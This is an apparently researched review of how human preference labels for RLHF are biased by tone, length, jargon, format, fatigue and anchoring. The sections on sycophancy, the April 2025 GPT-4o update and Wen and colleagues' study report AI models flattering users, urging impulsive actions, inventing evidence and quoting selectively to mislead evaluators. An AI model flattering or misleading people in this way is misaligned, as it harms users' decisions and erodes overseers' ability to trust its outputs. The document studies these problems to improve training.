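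The researchers acknowledge that their own annotations are not strictly unbiased. The responses also differed in more than tone, because the model wrote each one from scratch. Cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. That may explain why they contained fewer errors, but not why crowd workers reported more errors in them.

The experiment shows that annotators' error marks went in the wrong direction, but not why. Confident wording might stop annotators from checking a claim, or they might check it and give it the benefit of the doubt. Records of what they looked up could show whether they checked.

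Assertiveness also correlated strongly with overall scores, at 0.68, although good answers may simply sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues suggest that training on such scores could make models overconfident. They found that the RLHF-trained Llama 2 13B sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of quality. The two models differ in many other ways, so they call this evidence preliminary.

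### Fluent and technical wording

Processing fluency theory predicts that annotators will prefer plain, smooth prose to jargon because it is easier to read. But jargon can also make a writer seem knowledgeable, which might lead annotators to trust the response.

When Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o write the same answers with and without jargon, people preferred the jargon version only 20.9% of the time. This suggests that people prefer fluent text, or simply that they want answers they understand. The annotators were crowd workers, and GPT-4o was instructed to write the jargon version for technical readers and the other for non-experts. A specialist who asked the same question might have chosen differently, so a label against jargon can be wrong for that user.

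Technical wording did not hide factual errors from crowd workers in the study by Hosking and colleagues either. As the table shows, they marked similar numbers of errors in simple and complex responses, while the researchers found fewer in the complex ones. Technical wording did seem to hide repetition, which the researchers found in 15.2% of complex responses and crowd workers in only 3.2%.

The evidence on smooth prose comes from scientific writing rather than AI responses. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that readers tended to prefer texts polished by a language model over the human originals, especially for clarity and excitement. The effects were moderate, and some readers clearly preferred the originals. The prompts often asked the model to improve clarity, so the polished texts may actually have been clearer. A test of whether polish misleads readers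 would need to check whether it also makes them more likely to believe a false claim.

Citations, another sign of expertise, can put people off. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a strong negative association between human judges' preferences and both the number of citations in a response and mismatched citations. Neither association was as strong for LLM judges.

### People's tastes and models' tastes

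The difference between human annotators and LLM judges matters because researchers often cite findings about models as evidence of what people like. Two papers with similar titles are easy to confuse in this way. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji studied crowd workers and experts as well as language models, while *Style Outweighs Substance* is about LLM judges.

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared people's and reward models' preferences on the same pairs of answers. Reward models preferred the padded answers 60.1% of the time and those with jargon 47.5%, far more often than people did. Across five features (padding, jargon, structure, flattery and vagueness), the amount of the feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12 on average) and positively with a reward model's (+0.36). A model trained on preference labels can therefore exaggerate a preference that people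 have, or acquire one that people don't show when only that feature varies.

LLM judges also reward length. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling the length of an answer to a medical question was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the judges' rankings. This doesn't show whether doctors or patients would have preferred the longer answer.

### When the longer answer is better

Chatbot Arena voters and PRISM participants judged answers to their own prompts, so if they preferred longer answers, they may have wanted more detail. Chen, Zheng and Zhu searched the PRISM participants' written comments and found that 24% had asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, while 7% had asked for a shorter one. Their method missed most requests of both kinds, so the true shares are probably higher.

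This isn't surprising, since half of the PRISM answers had at most 57 words, and someone who wants a longer answer than that won't necessarily want one of more than 500 words.

Participants also differed consistently in how much they valued length. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, so their ratings reflected a taste they could put into words. But a participant one standard deviation more inclined to ask for short answers gave length only 0.78 points less weight, against an average of 5.56, so many people who asked for brevity may still have rated longer answers higher.

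Some of the preference for longer answers may come from a mistaken belief that they are more accurate. Participants considered longer answers more "factual and informative", but that impression had almost no relationship with the share of numbers and names in the text, a rough measure of how much information it contained for its length. The survey asked about both qualities in one question, so we can't tell whether participants thought the longer answers were more accurate or just more complete.

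Tone can likewise be part of what the user asked for. Chen, Chiang and colleagues found that on Chatbot Arena, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat them 54% of the time. The researchers think the result for negative answers reflects prompts such as "Roast me", where the user wanted a harsh answer.

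## Why do annotators favour flattering answers and persuasive errors?

Few users say plainly whether they want approval or criticism, as someone who types "Roast me" does. Suppose a user writes, "I'm lending my brother my savings. He'll pay me back by summer, and I think it's the right thing to do. Any thoughts?" One response praises the user's generosity, while the other asks whether the user could manage without the money and suggests putting the terms in writing. An annotator who chooses the first may be encouraging sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse.

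Annotators can see when a response agrees with the user, but they don't know when they are rewarding a persuasive error. If a response argues well for a false answer and they can't check it, they may choose it while trying their best to reward accuracy. A response can also do both by defending a false belief that the user has stated. Knowing more about the user would then help an annotator judge whether agreement was welcome, but not whether the belief was true.

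### Reasons to reward agreement

An annotator might prefer the praise because they would also lend a brother money. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs, would then make the agreeing response seem better argued. A second annotator might think the loan unwise but assume that the user has already decided and wants support. A third might find it rude to question a stranger's brother.

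All three produce the same label, but only the second annotator has considered what the user wanted. Judged by user intent, the label is correct if the user wanted support, even though they may lose the money, and wrong if they wanted help with the decision.

Researchers could separate these reasons by recording each annotator's own opinion of the loan and telling some of them that the user wants frank advice. Being told this should change the second annotator's choice, but it would have less effect on someone who shares the user's view, because the praise would still seem like the sounder advice. Existing datasets rarely include either piece of information, so most of the evidence is about how often annotators reward agreement and does little to explain why.

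### How often the more agreeable response wins

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then estimated how well these features predicted annotators' choices, using the formula

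P(A chosen over B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Each φ is +1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and each α is the weight of that feature. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not been fitted to, about the same as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which response annotators preferred, though authoritativeness predicted better in some versions of the analysis. The effects were small, with no single feature changing a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Annotators also favoured truthful responses.

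Agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, sorted users' claims as valid, invalid, contested or impossible to verify. A language model did the sorting and scored each response from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). On 299 examples, its labels for whether a response agreed inappropriately matched the majority of three researchers 92% of the time.

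They applied this to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries. The two responses were equally agreeable in 40% to 70% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. When one was more agreeable, annotators chose it about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment.

The next table breaks the results down by the type of claim. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons in which the chosen response was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable:

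| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of annotators' preference for agreement comes from cases where agreeing was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that models flatter users because annotators generally like agreement. They add that a model trained on many valid claims might still learn to associate agreement with reward, and then agree with users who are wrong.

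Chatbot Arena is the clear exception. Its voters preferred agreement most strongly when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid. They were users of the site, while crowd workers or recruited annotators made the choices in the other two datasets. A user with a real dispute may be more eager to hear that they are right than someone chatting with a model as part of a job. But the datasets also contain different prompts and responses, so we can't conclude that the voters' role caused the difference.

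Sycophancy has sources other than human labels. Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed. Using LLM judges doesn't necessarily remove it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from an LLM judge whose rubrics emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. That model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with rubrics that played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to cause this, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

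### People rating advice about themselves

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on how people react to approval. The version published in *Science* (2026) added a third.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined they had written a post from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. Forum members had judged the author to be in the wrong. Participants read an AI reply that sided with either the author or the forum. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o. The model had hidden instructions to treat their actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

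The table compares people who received approval with those who received criticism, in points on seven-point scales:

| Experiment | Participants | Quality of the response | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the AI's tone | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the stated author of the reply | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
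| Participant's own conflict | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

People who received approval also trusted the adviser more and said they were more likely to return to it. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. A developer who trained only on the quality ratings would therefore reward replies that made people less willing to apologise.

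Some of those ratings may have been fair, however. The critical model in the live experiment had to disapprove of whatever the participant had done, and the researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts. Some participants had probably behaved reasonably, so they had good reason to rate its unfair criticism lower. The imagined conflicts are better evidence because outsiders had at least judged the author to be wrong, though they all came from one online community.

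Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Their results therefore can't show whether participants were rewarding flattery or punishing criticism.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, addressed this by including an ordinary assistant. They left one version of GPT-5.4-mini unchanged, told another to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, and gave two others instructions that made them mildly or strongly sycophantic. Before the user studies, they tested how often each version gave accurate answers while a simulated user argued against it. The accuracy-focused version scored 81.9%, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

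In the user studies, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and another 198 got feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the accuracy-focused version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, although it was instructed to be respectful. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly better than the ordinary one.

This suggests that people may penalise disagreement more than they reward extra flattery. It fits the politeness explanation, since participants seem to have experienced disagreement as a lack of respect. But the ordinary version already sided with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time on one test, so there may have been little left to gain by flattering people more. Each study also had only about 50 people per version, which is a small sample for detecting small differences.

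Feeling understood may matter as well. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week experiment in which 1,364 people regularly discussed personal topics with an AI. Participants with a sycophantic AI ended up almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than for participants with a neutral AI. A statistical analysis linked this difference mainly to feeling understood, finding the conversations helpful and being in a better mood, rather than to becoming more certain of one's views. If users value being understood, an annotator who expects them to like a supportive response may be right.

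### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A 2025 update to ChatGPT shows why reading users correctly may not be enough. OpenAI released the update, to its GPT-4o model, on 24 and 25 April. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. For this update, it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and probably amplified the problem.

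Suppose, for example, that a flattering response scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main signal but 2 points higher on users' ratings. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering response gets the higher total when 2w > 1 − w, which means w is above one third. Raising w past that point can switch training from favouring frankness to favouring flattery, even if users' tastes stay the same and they honestly rate what they like.

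Before release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. The automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. OpenAI released it based on their response and later said this had been the wrong decision.

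By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

We can't tell how much of the problem the thumbs ratings caused. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no test that removed only those ratings. Users may also have had other reasons for liking the new version, since OpenAI meant the update to improve the model's personality.

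Still, the ratings came from the people who had written the prompts, so no annotator had to guess what they liked. An annotator who predicted every thumbs-up perfectly would have passed on the same preference for agreeable answers. Momentary approval also differs from user intent, which is what the user wanted to achieve. The person lending money to a brother might enjoy the praise and give it a thumbs-up, but have wanted help making a good decision. Developers can see the difference only if they ask users later or find out how things went, as Liang and colleagues did in their shopping experiment.

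### When the annotator cannot spot the mistake

Sharma and colleagues tested agreement and persuasion together. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that a penny dropped from the Empire State Building would injure someone. In each prompt, a user stated one of these as their own view and asked for a comment. A truthful response explained why the user was wrong, while a sycophantic one argued that the user was right.

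Five crowd workers compared the two responses for each misconception. They usually preferred the truthful one, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, those that Claude 2 rated more likely to be true. The workers hadn't stated the beliefs themselves, and the researchers told them not to check facts elsewhere. Their mistakes are therefore better evidence of how well people recognise a bad argument than of how much they enjoy agreement.

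The reward model used to train Claude 2 also usually scored the full correction higher, but it scored the sycophantic response higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. When the truthful response was only a sentence like "I don't think that's right", the sycophantic one scored higher 95% of the time. The sycophantic response was a full paragraph, though, so it may have scored higher for its detail.

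The sycophantic responses were also unusually persuasive. The researchers had told a model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 responses for each misconception and kept the one a reward model scored highest. The results show how people and reward models handle deliberately misleading arguments, but not how often ordinary training produces them. Some of the misconceptions are also debatable. The hardest group includes the claim that processed food has made modern diets worse, and the researchers acknowledge that a few may be true.

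In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether a model could become misleading without being told to deceive. They had people judge answers from models before and after reinforcement learning, without saying which version had written each answer.

For the reading task, 35 freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged answers to questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. Each question had two possible answers, and the model argued for one of them. The annotators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could write tests and run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

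The researchers trained the reading model once with a reward model built for that task and once with one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human labels to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests. They chose this reward because the annotators also relied on simple tests.

Training made the models more convincing but barely more accurate. In the table, false approvals are wrong answers that annotators accepted as correct, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The error rates cover all judgements:

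| Task and reward | False approvals before | False approvals after | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

With the task-specific reward model, the annotators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. They were still careful. In the reading task they used the full three minutes for both versions, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

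The trained reading model argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence, and it sometimes quoted real passages selectively to support a wrong answer. The untrained one was easier to catch because it might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Faulty programs from the trained model were harder to read, so annotators relied more on their own tests. Those programs often passed the tests, while the untrained model's faulty programs typically failed the first one.

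When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for answers that were actually correct, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled annotators far less often, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to cause this problem. Rewarding answers that annotators approve of also rewards the mistakes they miss, and each round of training can make those mistakes more common.

Liang and colleagues' later shopping experiment supports part of this finding. Customers gave a chatbot's advice good ratings at first but often regretted it later. They couldn't see the products' features, though, whereas Wen and colleagues' annotators had all the information they needed to find the right answer but too little time to use it. Wen and colleagues used small models, with around 7 billion parameters, trained for a single task, so the increase may not be the same size in current assistants.

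### Would more time, expertise or sources help?

The annotators on the reading task had three minutes, which was too little time to check the answers properly. A passage of 5,000 tokens has about 3,800 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Groups of three to five people without a time limit produced the dataset's correct answers, so people can evidently answer the questions when they have longer. With 15 minutes, the annotators might have caught many of the errors they missed in three.

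But giving annotators more time to label the training data may not be enough. The task-specific reward model learned from people who had no time limit, yet the model trained with it still became better at misleading people in a hurry. The reward model may have learned only part of what careful annotators look for. Wen and colleagues didn't test the trained model on unhurried annotators, so we don't know whether its arguments would have fooled them too.

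They also didn't compare experts with beginners. The student programmers approved wrong answers more often despite their experience with Python, but specialists in the same kind of problem might have done better. Expertise does help with some errors. Hosking and colleagues found many factual mistakes in assertive responses that crowd workers had missed, although they were also checking more carefully than a paid worker might.

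Sources help most when an annotator knows what to look up. If Sharma and colleagues' crowd workers had been able to search the web, they could probably have identified many of the misconceptions. Web access would help less with selective quotation, because the quoted sentence is in the passage. Annotators would have to read the surrounding text to see that the quotation doesn't support the answer, which again takes time. A later section considers tools that could help with these checks.

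These remedies are less useful against flattery. An annotator can consult sources to check whether a loan agreement is legally binding, but not whether the user wanted encouragement. Scepticism about the adviser may not protect users either. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Participants trusted the reply less when they were told it came from an AI, but its approval made them feel just as sure that they were right.

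## How do the format and conditions of labelling change the labels?

Besides setting time limits, developers decide whether annotators score responses or compare them, which response they see first, what instructions they get and how much they are paid. Each of these choices can change a label even when the responses stay the same.

Developers can remove some of these effects by varying the condition at random. For instance, if annotators tend to favour the response on the left, developers can show each response there half the time. Randomising doesn't help when a condition changes what annotators look for, because there may be no neutral condition to average towards.

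### Scoring responses or comparing them

The scores annotators give to individual responses are often inconsistent with the choices annotators make when comparing two responses. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had annotators score responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, from 1 to 7. Separately, annotators chose the better of two responses or called them equal. The scores also imply a choice, since a response scored 6 should be preferred to one scored 4. On 500 pairs, the annotators' choice differed from the one implied by the scores 59.4% of the time.

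Most of those differences involved ties. In 45% of all pairs, one method produced a winner and the other a tie, while the two methods produced opposite winners in 14.2%. The match was still poor, at 40.6% of pairs, compared with the 33% expected by chance given each method's mix of answers.

The format probably isn't responsible for all of this, since annotators also disagree when they use the same format. When comparing responses, a fourth annotator agreed with the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even when a tie called by only one side counted as half an agreement. The format's effect is also unclear. According to the paper's summary, annotators gave denser responses higher scores but cared more about accuracy when comparing. In one of its examples, however, they preferred the dense response when comparing and marked it down when scoring.

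Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, made a cleaner comparison by having the same people score responses and choose between them at different times. They recruited 33 annotators through a graduate computer science course and used 720 pairs from HH-RLHF. An annotator's choice matched their own scores 60% of the time and contradicted them about 12% of the time. Annotators agreed with themselves across the two tasks about as often as two different people agreed on the same task, which was 54% of the time when scoring and 59% when choosing.

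Some of those changes would have happened even if the format had stayed the same, because people don't always make the same choice twice. Dsouza and Kovatchev didn't repeat either task, so they couldn't measure this inconsistency and subtract it.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also looked for pairs that were ambiguous in both formats, counting a pair as ambiguous if two annotators gave answers at least three points apart on a five-point scale. About 10% of the scores and 13% of the comparisons were ambiguous, but the two sets had an overlap of only 0.25, where 1 would mean they were identical. They conclude that very few items are ambiguous under every format. A developer who discards disputed pairs would therefore discard mostly different ones after switching formats. With only two annotators per item, though, one careless answer could make a clear item look ambiguous, so even repeating the same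 format might have produced a different list.

Many developers collect comparisons because they expect them to be more reliable than scores. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that comparisons are of higher quality. They reported a kappa of 0.40 for comparisons and 0.38 for preferences inferred from scores, and combining the two kinds of label didn't raise agreement. They judged quality mainly by agreement, so their results don't show which format better reflects what users want. Both studies used judgements of AI responses, so the finding applies directly to preference labels, but alternating between formats would only blend two somewhat different judgements.

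The format can also change which model seems better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, then had each pick the best of 64 responses to a prompt. People judged the picks against responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table shows how much each reward model raised Alpaca's win rate, in percentage points:

| How people judged the picks | Reward model trained on scores | Reward model trained on comparisons |
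|---|---|---|
| Comparing responses | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| Scoring responses | +5.0 | +4.3 |

Training on comparisons looked much better when people compared the results, and slightly worse when they scored them. The gap in scores was only 0.7 points on 553 prompts, which could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude that the advantage disappeared than that it reversed. Because GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied the training labels for both reward models, the experiment shows how the format affects people's evaluation of a model, but not how each kind of human label would affect training.

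### Which response comes first

Suppose that response A scores d points more than B, and annotators unknowingly add b points to whichever response they see first. The Bradley–Terry formula, with β = 1, then gives

P(A chosen) = σ(d + b) if A comes first, and σ(d − b) if B comes first.

With d = 1 and b = 0.5, annotators choose A 82% of the time when it comes first and 62% when it comes second. If the order is random, the average is 72%, close to the 73% they would reach without bias. Randomising therefore removes nearly all the distortion, though it makes the labels slightly noisier. A developer who always puts the new model's response first would keep the full bias.

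Recent tests on preference labels found little sign that people favour a response because of its position. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, randomly placed responses on the left or right and found no significant preference for either position. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators chose the first response in 43% of cases and the second in 37%. But the first responses had received more top scores when annotators judged them one at a time (23% against 16%), so the researchers attribute the difference to quality. Both studies used pairs from HH-RLHF, and position could still matter for longer responses or larger sets.

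Randomising the order of the responses doesn't correct an individual label. When Bansal and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo as an annotator, they asked it about every pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its answer changed. This check would work less well with human annotators, who might remember the pair.

### The parts annotators skip

De Langis and colleagues mainly wanted to know how annotators read. They recruited 300 people online to judge 1,000 pairs, with three annotators per pair. The software blurred all the text except where the annotator moved the mouse, so the researchers could record which words people read, in what order and for how long. They call the dataset PreferRead.

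Annotators rarely skipped words at the beginning of a response but skipped more as it went on, especially in responses they rejected. They skipped an average of about 22 words in the rejected response and 16 in the chosen one. De Langis and colleagues think people often recognise the weaker response early and stop reading it closely. An annotator who does this could miss a correction, a warning or a serious mistake near the end.

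The recordings don't prove that people made up their minds before they skipped text. Some may have chosen a response partly because they had read more of it. To find out, researchers could move an important sentence between the beginning and the end of a response and see whether the choice changes. Swapping the left and right responses wouldn't help, because each ending moves with its response.

In 54% of trials, annotators went back to a section they had already left. They re-read the response they eventually chose in 38.4% of cases, compared with 25.4% for the rejected response and 26.1% for the prompt. Among those who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen response last. Annotators may therefore re-read to confirm their choice, without checking what they missed in the other response. They also re-read the prompt less often than the chosen response, even though the prompt contains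 most of the evidence about what the user wanted.

Annotators agreed more often when they re-read something, but less often when they went back and forth between the responses. Those who disagreed also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315 for those who agreed. Slow reading may therefore be a sign of difficulty as much as care. Annotators read almost the same share of the words whether they agreed or not, so you couldn't tell from an agreement rate that they had skipped the ends of responses.

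These are real preference labels, but the method may have influenced them. Some pilot participants complained that uncovering text with a mouse slowed them down, which could have encouraged skipping. De Langis and colleagues suggest adding comprehension questions about the later parts of responses, but didn't test whether this changes the labels.

### Instructions and screen design

Developers can also influence what annotators count as better. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to move people's choices towards the rule that a training algorithm assumes. Participants compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle in a simple computer game. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching the goal.

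People can compare these paths in at least two sensible ways. They can add up the points each path has earned so far, called its partial return, or work out its regret, the number of points it has given up compared with the best possible play. Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from the goal, so driving straight there earns 50 − 10 = 40 points. One path makes three moves towards the goal, while another makes three moves away from it and collects the only two coins on the map.

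The first path has earned −3 points and the second −1, so partial return favours the second. But the second path leaves the vehicle 13 moves from the goal, where it can finish with at most −1 + 50 − 13 = 36 points. The second path has a regret of 4 and the first has a regret of zero, so regret favours the first. Two annotators who both want the vehicle to earn as many points as possible could give opposite labels because they understand the question differently.

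Showing participants each path's partial return or regret shifted their choices towards whichever measure was shown, although nobody told them to use it. Teaching people to calculate one of the measures also shifted their choices towards that measure. Changing only the wording of the question was less consistent, with a significant effect for some measures and settings but not others.

Training didn't always carry over to a new task. After learning a measure in the delivery game, some participants judged paths in a different game with a spaceship. The judgements of those who had learned partial return moved closer to that measure in the new game, but the judgements of those who had learned regret did not. The researchers suspect that calculating regret while learning a second game was tiring, and that group did report more trouble focusing.

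Getting annotators to follow an assumed rule doesn't guarantee that their labels will work better for training, either. Labels from people trained to use regret led to near-optimal play more often than labels from untrained people, but labels from people trained to use partial return did comparatively poorly. Alternating between the two would mix standards, so a developer has to decide which one the label should record.

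The participants labelled their preferences between game paths, not AI responses. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that in most RLHF for language models, annotators judge single responses, where the difference between these measures largely disappears. The difference could return when annotators judge part of a long conversation, such as a clarifying question that only helps later.

Less is known about how the labelling interface affects labels. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) tested a new design with six trained annotators at Google. With the old design, they chose the best of five summaries. With the new one, they ranked as many of the best summaries as they liked and could highlight matching words in the text. Average agreement on the top choice (kappa) fell from 0.59 to 0.46.

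The new design may not have caused the drop in kappa, because the task had also become harder and the annotators had used the old screen for at least six months. Kappa recovered to 0.52 in the last 100 annotations, which suggests that unfamiliarity was part of the problem. A fairer test would randomly assign new annotators to one design or the other, with the same task and summaries. That would measure the effect of the screen, but it wouldn't show which screen produced labels closer to what users want.

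All six annotators said the highlighting was useful, although one of them never used it. Gooding and colleagues suspect that the annotators may have felt obliged to praise their employer's new tool. To find out whether a design helps, developers should check what annotators do with it as well as ask for their opinions.

### Fatigue, time and pay

Annotators may judge differently after an hour of work than at the start. The evidence comes mostly from tasks other than labelling AI responses. Beck's doctoral thesis, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), reports that people labelling social media posts became slightly less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as the task went on. Splitting the questions across two screens also changed their labels.

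Tiredness could explain the first result, but people may also have grown used to offensive language. Showing the posts in a random order would prevent the same ones from always coming last, but it wouldn't undo the overall decline in posts labelled hateful. When annotators compare two responses, a change that affected both equally would cancel out. But if tired annotators rely more on length or formatting, randomising the order of the prompts wouldn't help, because the longer response would gain whichever prompts came last.

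In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied time and pay in a task with known correct answers. They showed 2,784 people ten tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the values themselves and made some wrong.

Half of the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus didn't improve accuracy. It may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or participants may already have been doing their best. Money also can't help much if people don't understand the task, and participants caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for reporting emissions, compared with 82% of misspelt or invented numbers.

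Total time on the task had almost no correlation with accuracy. After the researchers controlled for other factors, people who spent longer were more accurate, but they also rejected more correct values. Participants set their own pace, so these results can't show what a time limit would do. A developer could find out by randomly assigning annotators different time limits or rates of pay for the same preference task. Combining labels from hurried and unhurried annotators would dilute any effect of haste without removing it.

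### Starting from a machine's suggestion

To save time, developers can have a model propose a label for a person to check. The person may then rely too heavily on the suggestion, a tendency called anchoring, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. For example, an annotator who learns that an LLM judge picked the longer of two responses could look for reasons to agree, even if they might otherwise have preferred the shorter one.

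Beck and colleagues tested whether people accept suggestions more readily when rejecting them takes more work. Some participants only had to mark a wrong suggested value as incorrect, while others also had to enter the right one. The extra step led people to reject fewer values, both wrong and correct, so accuracy didn't fall. It was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors.

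Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong made no significant difference to how participants treated the next seven. Their general attitude to AI mattered more, as sceptical participants caught more errors and were more accurate. No group worked from the tables without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how far the suggestions changed people's answers.

Applying this to preference labels takes some guesswork. A participant could check an emissions value against the table, but an annotator comparing two explanations often has nothing so definite to go by. Suggestions might therefore influence annotators more, or they might influence them less if people trust their own taste more than their reading of a table.

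Anchoring would also make agreement rates misleading. Beck and colleagues note that several annotators may agree because they all saw the same suggestion, and cite earlier work in which errors from pre-labelled data were more systematic than those from human labelling alone. A developer could hide the suggestion from a random group of annotators and compare their labels with everyone else's. This would be more useful than suggesting a response at random, which would give neither response an advantage but save no work. For the final dataset, annotators could record their own choice before seeing the model's.

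### Could distressed annotators change what models learn?

Some annotators spend their working day reading about violence, abuse or suicide. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that prolonged strain might make annotators prefer responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. A model trained on their labels could then learn to comfort users for longer before suggesting practical help.

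This is a hypothesis that the paper doesn't test on annotators. It cites evidence of strain among content moderators and people who label harmful material, whose working arrangements are sometimes similar to those of preference labellers. Nobody outside the companies knows how often the same people also do preference labelling, or whether strain changes their preferences.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show how a small effect could persist in a large dataset. Suppose annotators under strain produce a fraction f of the labels, and strain raises their chance of choosing the more comforting response by δ. The chance across the whole dataset then rises by f × δ. In one of their examples, f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, so the chance rises by 3 points. For two evenly matched responses, a rise from 50% to 53% would give the comforting one a score advantage of log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12.

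Reinforcement learning could enlarge that advantage. In the idealised case, it multiplies the odds of the comforting response by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the earlier model. If λ were 0.1, the odds would more than triple. These values are only illustrative, because nobody has measured f or δ for preference labels.

Collecting more labels wouldn't remove the shift, and shared working conditions among annotators would make it harder to measure. In another of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and the answers of people in the same group have a correlation of 0.1. Their labels would contain about as much independent information as labels from 48 unrelated people.

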